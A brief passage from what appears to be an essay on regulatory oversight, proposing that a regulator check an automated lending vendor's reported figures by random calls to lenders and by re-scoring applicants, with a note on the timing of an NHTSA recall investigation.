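A regulator should also check the vendor's figures. It could call 300 of the 3,000 lenders, chosen at random, and ask whether they had received the notice and finished the review. At ten minutes each, the calls would take 50 hours, and the regulator could estimate the share of lenders that had finished, accurate to about four percentage points. It could also ask the vendor to score a sample of the March applicants again a few months later. NHTSA's investigation of the school bus recall began a year after Waymo had installed the fix in every car.
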